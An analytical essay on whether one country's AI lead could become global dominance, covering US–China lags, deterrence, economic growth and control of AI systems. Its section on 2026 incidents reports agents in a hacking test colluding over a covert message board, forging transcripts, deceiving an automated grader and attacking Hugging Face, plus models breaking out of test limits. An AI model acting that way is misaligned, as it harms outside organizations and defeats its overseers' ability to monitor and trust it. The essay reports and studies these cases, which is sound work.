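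But automation would make the weights more valuable to steal. Today, much of a company's skill is in the heads of hundreds of people, and a thief who copied its model would not get that skill. If the model itself did the research, the thief would get the research skill too. Spying would also get faster. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up more than spying because spies would still be human, but AI that can run a laboratory could probably also help break into one.

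The laboratories also have trouble controlling their own AI. Parrack lists several occasions in 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, and reports that the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. An agent that can escape might take secrets with it or give an intruder a way in. Parrack considers this a reason for pacing, since slower development would give companies time to improve their security before their models became even more valuable to thieves.

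Whether a company could keep its work secret probably depends on how early it prepares. Security against a hostile state takes a long time to build, and a company that started during a takeoff of a few months would not finish in time.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

All the lag measurements compare models that outsiders can test, but companies often have better ones. AISI notes that Claude Mythos 5, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, is not Anthropic's most capable model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 did better than Mythos Preview at substituting for the company's own researchers. These internal systems would matter most in an intelligence explosion, because they would be doing the research.

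Comparing release dates can therefore make the American lead look too small. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in September and releases it immediately. The release dates are four months apart, although the Chinese company is eight months behind. Release dates would understate the lead even more if American companies spent longer on safety testing or kept their strongest models for internal use.

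Estimates may also overstate China's lag if companies such as DeepSeek hold back their strongest models. Chinese companies have often released their best models quickly, but they may not continue to. EconoTimes has described a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers, partly by comparing them with the global frontier, and allows public release of the lowest tier under certain conditions.

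Secrecy also makes it hard to measure the gaps between American companies. Two companies with equal public models might have internal models that are six months apart, and neither would necessarily know. The best way to find out would be for the same outside evaluator to test both companies' internal models confidentially.

### Are these leads large enough for a singleton?

Present leads don't look large enough for the first advanced AI to dominate. The top American companies seem to be three or four months apart at most, and they take turns leading. China's best public models are within about eight months of America's. That lag has shrunk in months while the gap in scores has stayed about the same, which is what Kokotajlo's corrected argument predicts when most progress comes from discoveries that followers can use.

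In Bostrom's example, however, a six-month lead is enough, because the last stage of takeoff takes three months. The United States may already be six months ahead of China. The most important number is therefore the ratio of the actual lead to the length of the last stage, and in his example that ratio is two. If the top two companies are three months apart, the last stage would have to take six weeks to produce the same ratio.

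A longer lag between companies' internal models could also change the answer. If confidential tests showed one company a year ahead of every rival, a last stage of six months would be enough. If AI progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at six months, that would be another strong warning, because it would mean that followers were no longer benefiting from the leader's discoveries.

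## Whether a technical lead becomes dominance over other states

Even if one country's AI gets a year ahead of everyone else's, rival countries will still have their armies, factories and, in several cases, nuclear weapons. To dominate them, the leading country would have to make those weapons useless, or outgrow the other economies so far that nobody could resist it.

### Disarming a nuclear power

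A country that can destroy its enemy's cities can be safe from invasion even if its army is weaker. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point about North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organization RAND. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a great power. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but cannot safely invade it, and has failed to make it give up its nuclear program. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed one.

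The protection comes from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. To overcome it, a leader in AI would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or disable the systems the rival's government uses to order a launch. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat all three.

To destroy a rival's weapons first, the leader would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores and hit them all at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse them against the real opponent. If the rival had 200 warheads and the leader had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance for each warhead, it would be 82 percent. These figures assume that failures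 are independent, but a single mistake about where the submarines hide could leave dozens of warheads intact.

Missile defense would face decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and a rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon notes that worry about American defenses seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. An attack on a rival's command systems would probably disable them only for a while, so the leading state would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the systems recovered. A worried rival could also cut its command systems off more thoroughly from outside networks.

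Fearon argues more generally that intelligence cannot replace missing information. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can know the result in advance. An AI also could not reliably estimate the chance that a first strike would succeed, because there is no record of similar attacks to learn from.

The obvious reply is that a superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could get past cyberdefenses, disable command systems and outperform anything the enemy had. A general in 1900 who listed every threat to a fortress would have left out the atomic bomb. Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows,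 no defense is worth discussing. Racing for such powers would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. But he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort another country's leaders.

Nobody can rule out a wonder weapon, but that doesn't make one likely. The leader would also have to build it and trust it enough to risk its own cities on its first use. One weakness in Fearon's argument is that countermeasures take time. A rival might isolate its command systems in months, but it would need years to build new submarines. If the leader's advantage appeared within a few months, the rival would have to rely mostly on the forces it already had. The argument is therefore most convincing if takeoff is slow, or if the leader also needs years to build its sensors and interceptors.

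The leader might not have to disarm its rival completely. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly get a country its way, from an overwhelming one, which would do so with almost no losses. A country sure to win a war but likely to lose two cities would have only a decisive advantage, and most governments would not use it.

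A country that leads in AI could still win smaller contests. Fearon expects that early users of AI on the battlefield could seize or defend marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He compares a serious dispute between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country with better AI might get its way over a disputed island, but a government fighting for its own survival would accept a much higher risk.

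### The American atomic monopoly

The closest historical parallel is the period between the first American atomic test in July 1945 and the first Soviet one in August 1949. During those years, the United States could attack Soviet cities without risking atomic retaliation. It did not come to rule the world, and it had trouble winning even much smaller disputes. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift, not the bombers, saved the city.

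The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in parts, and a team needed about two days to assemble each one. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. In a war, the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had defeated Germany despite losing about 27 million people, and in 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million without making it surrender.

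American leaders also had little desire to start another war. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack would be immoral. Some people disagreed, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Others saw no hurry, such as General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project and thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up.

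The United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, including uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would dispose of its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it never took effect.

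The two sides disagreed largely about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets proposed instead that the United States disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin might have refused any terms, since he already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one.

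This history shows that a country can have a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon and still not rule the world. But it is a single case, and AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make dominance either harder or easier. An AI leader would face rivals that already had nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none during the American monopoly. But owning a few atomic bombs did not help the United States build bombers faster or find Soviet laboratories, while AI could help with production, spying and sabotage at the same time. American restraint is also weaker evidence because the country had few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them.

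### Rivals that act first

A rival can attack the leader's AI project while its own weapons still work, before finding out whether the leader can disarm it. This is the danger of war in the "Manhattan Trap".

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat could keep the peace. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. A government that expected this would not make the bid.

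Hendrycks and colleagues think that states already have good reason to behave this way, but that the arrangement would have to be maintained. They say governments should discuss which projects would provoke an attack, find ways to check on one another, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes building superintelligence, so the state has to know how far the rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives examples of how a state could misjudge this. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or they might count chips carefully and miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's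 R1 surprised them in January 2025. Spying closely enough to avoid such mistakes would also help a state steal the technology, so each side would have another reason to hide its work.

Deciding what should trigger sabotage is also hard. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A reply below their essay defends the scheme and proposes a threshold of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which would probably take months to produce superintelligence and so leave time to intervene. But the leading companies are approaching that threshold gradually, and a Chinese official would find it hard to tell when the research had become fully automated.

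Sabotage might also fail. A country can rebuild data centers, move its training elsewhere or put the machines underground. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* expresses doubt that saboteurs could deny a rival progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

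But saboteurs only need to delay a project long enough for rivals to catch up. A six-month delay would erase a six-month lead, which may be about what the United States has over China now. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney adds that stealing a model's weights could also narrow the gap, without destroying anything.

Rivals might still not dare to sabotage the leader's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back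 down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are guesses, but they show that deterrence by sabotage can easily fail even if each step is more likely than not.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. This is a good reason to expect rivals to act, but a much weaker reason to expect a stable peace.

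### How likely a preventive attack is

In the RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that an AI race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a motive to attack and they judged attacking better than the alternatives. Their beliefs would matter more than the facts, so Chinese leaders might attack even if Fearon is right. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes RAND exercises about a foreign AGI project, in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favored more aggressive American responses.

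Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then copy the results, in which case sabotage would be self-defeating. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. The main danger might then come from the leader, which would have better weapons than its rivals and a clearer idea of what it stood to lose.

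Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: make it likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival that it has nothing to fear. These can conflict. A data center inside a mountain is hard to destroy, but building one would not reassure China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead.

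*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Such reassurance faces the same problem as Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, because a dominant country could break its promises. The usual penalty, a loss of reputation, might not deter a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. A later president might also have different goals from the one who made the promise, and voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained by it.

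But the promise would not have to be fully believable. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. They would then see a 10 percent risk of their government being destroyed this way. Anything that halved the 40 percent would cut that risk to 5 percent, which might make war look worse than waiting. Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI systems follow.

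### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone, a possibility Tom Davidson considers in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the leader's economy kept growing faster than the others, it could eventually produce almost all of the world's output without the country breaking international rules.

When all economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson thinks AGI and robots could end this pattern, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce still more output. In his simple model, larger economies grow faster:

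Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, Y is its output after time t, and k is a constant that sets the pace of growth. This is the growth equation for AI capability with r = 2, applied to whole economies, so an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate.

Suppose two blocs produce 60 and 40 percent of the world's output and share neither goods nor technology. If each bloc's growth rate is k times its output, a bloc that starts with Y units grows by a factor of 1/(1 − Ykt) in time t. The larger bloc has grown tenfold when kt is 0.015, and by then the smaller one has grown only 2.5-fold. They now produce 600 and 100 units, so the larger bloc's share has risen from 60 to about 86 percent.

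| Growth of the larger bloc | Growth of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 60% |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 67% |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98% |

In the equation, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite when the smaller bloc's has tripled. No real economy could produce infinite output, but Davidson thinks it plausible that advanced technology would let economies double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, a head start in AI would not make one country outgrow the others in this way.

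Davidson then considers four objections.

**Trade.** Countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the other 75 percent formed a bloc without it, then under the equation the American share would fall below 5 percent by the time that bloc had grown tenfold. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Davidson thinks AI could give the United States that much alone. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, the share would be 73 percent.)

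**Self-sufficiency.** No country makes everything it needs. American chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML that would take a long time to replace. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten separation to get better terms. But countries might not lose equally from a sudden end to trade. If the leader's output fell to a third while everyone else's fell only by half, 60 and 40 would become 20 and 20, erasing the leader's advantage.

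**Diffusion.** Davidson finds this objection the most convincing. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies invented elsewhere, and countries that are behind in AI could do the same with its products. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping foreign firms use them better. An American AI might show a German factory how to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, even to friendly democracies. Many Americans would oppose excluding those countries.

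Members of a winning bloc might decide not to leave other countries behind, because doing so would set a precedent that could be used against them. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

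He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is a group of democracies extending the present chip restrictions to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also make the effort. So although competition among American companies helps the United States stay ahead, it would also make it harder for the country to outgrow the rest of the world.

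A private company could coordinate itself more easily, but it would have to acquire much more. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of robots and factories would have to double them every month to pass that total in nine months, before a competitor caught up in AI. He thinks this is unlikely but not absurd.

### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

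Growth would slow as technology approached its limits, and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it would keep a lead in resources even after others caught up in technology.

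It is less clear whether resources in space could create dominance where none existed. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, unless the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or other celestial bodies, but a country far enough ahead might ignore it.

Davidson deliberately leaves military force out of his analysis, which limits what it can show about dominance. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country with 2 percent of world output could still prevent an invasion. It might keep governing itself while losing almost all its influence abroad and any share of outer space. It could also attack before it fell that far behind, although a gradual economic decline would give it no obvious moment to do so.

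### Telling an influential lead from a decisive one

A country with an influential lead wins more of its disputes, attracts allies and sells its technology on good terms. With a decisive lead, it could make even a nuclear power give up something vital. The American lead of the late 1940s was only influential by that standard, because the United States could not end the Berlin blockade by threats or stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb.

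The most useful military evidence would show whether an advantage lasts after rivals respond. If American sensors could follow every Chinese missile submarine for a year while China changed its routes and added decoys, Fearon's argument would be seriously weakened. Finding the same submarines once, before China knew about the sensors, would prove much less. Governments would keep such results secret, so outsiders might have to judge from how rivals behaved. But a country that suddenly dispersed its missiles or put them on higher alert would show only that it felt threatened, perhaps mistakenly.

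Three measurements would help in assessing the economic route: the share of world output that the leader and its partners produce, whether their growth rate rises as they get bigger, and how long other countries take to copy their new products. As with AI capability, the faster the leader grew, the further behind a given delay would leave followers.

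## Whether the builder's country changes what the system does

If one country's AI became strong enough to dominate everyone else, that country's laws and leaders could decide how it behaved only if people there controlled it. Without that control, the system might keep some behaviors from its training, but nobody could correct the bad ones.

The builder's country could still affect both how likely the developers are to keep control of the system and what people do with it if they keep control. Suppose an American official gives 100 points to a future shaped by a controlled American system, 60 to one shaped by a controlled Chinese system, and 0 to one in which nobody controls the AI. If developers in each country have a 50 percent chance of keeping control, the expected score is 50 for an American system and 30 for a Chinese one. But if hurrying cut the American developers' chance to 30 percent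 while the Chinese developers' chance stayed at 50, both systems would score 30, and the official would have no reason to prefer the American one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is one of the best-documented failures of control so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts, based on six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

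OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. But some, looking for a way to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and one used the store to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in under a week.

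Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute any flag without breaking into anything. They believed, wrongly, that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but teach the group something, choosing agents that had almost used up their budgets. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about how the grader worked.

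Cain describes two programs looking for a file that their task required, which makes the incident sound more innocent than it was. There were two models but hundreds of agents, and they were mainly trying to learn how to trick the grader. OpenAI had instructed them to use only the specified flaw. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. They also found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain such forgeries, though all those the investigators found were small tests.

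The agents understood what OpenAI wanted and did something else, which is evidence of misalignment but not evidence that they wanted power. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed altering transcripts were trying to fool the automated grader rather than people. They seem to have cared about getting a passing score and helping other agents. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to cooperate in certain cases, which could explain some of the teamwork.

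The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that it might have misled them without their noticing.

### Other companies' agents

Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had given it access by mistake. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

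Misbehavior was much more common in a British government test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts is less reassuring than it looks, because Claude had no chance to reach a real system in most of those transcripts, while AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

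That difference matters to a dispute about what such incidents mean. Anthropic told Congress that some of them were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that claim, according to a critic's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Misconfiguration at least partly explains the incidents in which Claude had been told that nothing was real, but it can't explain why Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in a test that was deliberately connected to the internet.

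The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. But no Chinese developer took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), whose participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so these incidents can't show whether Chinese agents behave better or worse. American companies may have more known incidents mainly because investigators have looked harder at them.

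### Why METR thought the risk was low

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause one. It claimed that the models probably weren't good at acting undetected, that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

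In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

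In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A model's limited ability is a good reason to trust it today, but that reason will weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic admits that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that its models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on such tests, and she thinks it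 is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

None of this shows that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Cheating on an impossible task is very different from trying to take power, and developers can learn from such failures. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed part of their training to improve safety. But a far more capable system that broke rules whenever this helped with its task could do enormous damage without trying to take power. After the incidents of 2026, it is hard to assume that the builder will control such a system by default, in America or anywhere else.

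### Politics in American and Chinese models

Researchers know much more about how the builder's country affects a model's political answers. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did.

The language of the question makes a large difference. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic.

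This kind of censorship doesn't show up in total refusal rates. Between July and September 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured how often models refused material based on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

By these totals, DeepSeek was no more restrictive than OpenAI. But the topics that stood out in DeepSeek's refusals included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's were broader, such as political animosity. An American company that avoids political arguments isn't hiding its own government's abuses from users.

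Neither country's models have a single set of values, however. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked popular models, in each of the six official languages of the United Nations, to describe politically important people, then compared the moral judgments in their answers. The judgments differed between regions and between languages. They also differed among American models, especially on progressive values, and between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at foreign users.

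A model's censorship can also be easy to remove. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes an open DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This should reassure anyone who fears that Chinese models will spread the party's views around the world. But if new owners can easily remove a model's political slant, they can probably add a new one easily too, so an American model would be no protection against propaganda if its owner wanted to produce some.

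A chatbot's opinions are also weak evidence of what a much more powerful system would do. Whether a model will discuss the Tiananmen massacre accurately may not predict whether it would help police find protesters. Some national assumptions could also be harder to detect than censorship. Rendall and colleagues cite the scholar James Johnson's warning that AI weapons could absorb the biases of the states and designers that produce them. For example, a system trained on one country's intelligence reports might consistently overestimate how aggressive that country's rival was.

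### Resistance to misuse

A builder does not control an AI in any useful sense if anyone can turn it against its user or use it to plan an attack. In 2025, NIST found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Agents that followed them sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

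A year later, this was no longer a distinctly Chinese problem. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none worked. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 was easier to hijack than the American closed models but harder than the other open models. It also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it software flaws to exploit without mentioning a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

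The gap between DeepSeek and Z.ai suggests that a company's own choices matter a great deal. Anthropic's strong biological safeguards suggest the same about American companies. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei counts them among the decisions that have lost Anthropic business. American law didn't require every company to adopt such safeguards.

### Country, company or open weights

Most of the Chinese models in these tests have open weights, while most of the American ones are closed. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, whoever built it. A closed model runs on its owner's computers, where the owner can add filters and ban customers. If OpenAI published GPT-5.5's weights, the model would become much easier to misuse, even though the country that built it would be the same.

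CAISI's method makes this difference larger. When CAISI tested safeguards, the American models had the filters that the public gets, but GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its own service. That shows what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it isn't a fair test of how careful the two companies are. A fairer test would compare open Chinese models with open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, on the same servers.

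Training data could explain some of the political differences. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese-language internet, so even an American model trained on it might be less frank in Chinese than in English.

A model might also refuse political questions because it is cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) has a good design for separating these explanations, with 58 pairs of requests, one political and one not, matched for harmfulness. Suppose Chinese models refuse 30 percent of the political requests and 20 percent of the others, while American models refuse 10 percent and 15 percent. The Chinese models' refusal rate is then 20 points higher than the American models' on the political requests but only 5 points higher on the others, so 15 points of the gap are specific to politics.

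Even this design can't fully separate the effect of a developer's country from the effects of other differences between companies. It compares four Chinese models with four American ones, and there are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, so the most lopsided possible result would occur by chance one time in 70. The results would also look the same if the Chinese models differed because their developers were younger or poorer companies.

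Safety practice also varies within countries. In December 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades in the C range for safety. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, were in the D range along with the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chinese laboratories do seem to disclose less, judging by Anthropic's count of those that had published safety test results. But publication is an imperfect measure of how careful a laboratory is, since it may test more than it reveals.

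Outside testing has been uneven too. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that American government tests of Chinese models had been slow and sporadic. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed within the government for months. The British institute had published tests only of American models until this year.

The builder's country therefore clearly affects political censorship, especially in Chinese-language answers. It may also affect how well a system resists misuse, but which company built the system and whether it was released openly explain at least part of that difference. There is no good comparison of whether American or Chinese agents are more likely to disobey their own developers, which matters most for control.

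### The law behind a controlled system

If developers do keep control, what the system does depends partly on who can give them orders. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Even if Z.ai's managers favored free speech, they could not lawfully sell a chatbot in Beijing that helped people campaign against the Communist Party.

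American companies have much more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse their government. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, later listed this refusal among the decisions that had hurt the company commercially. A Chinese company that publicly defied the army probably could not stay in business.

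But the American government can pressure companies too. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. This is much milder than the Chinese rules, because a company can ignore the standard if it gives up the government's business. The June export-control order that cut off access to Claude Fable 5, however, was mandatory.

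These laws apply to whoever runs a system, regardless of where it was trained. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the July attack, no Chinese official could tell the model what to do. A dictator's police could use an American model on their own machines, unless its developer had trained it to refuse or could switch it off. The user's country may therefore matter more than the builder's when anyone can copy the system, but if a system is so powerful that its builder never releases it, the builder is also the user.

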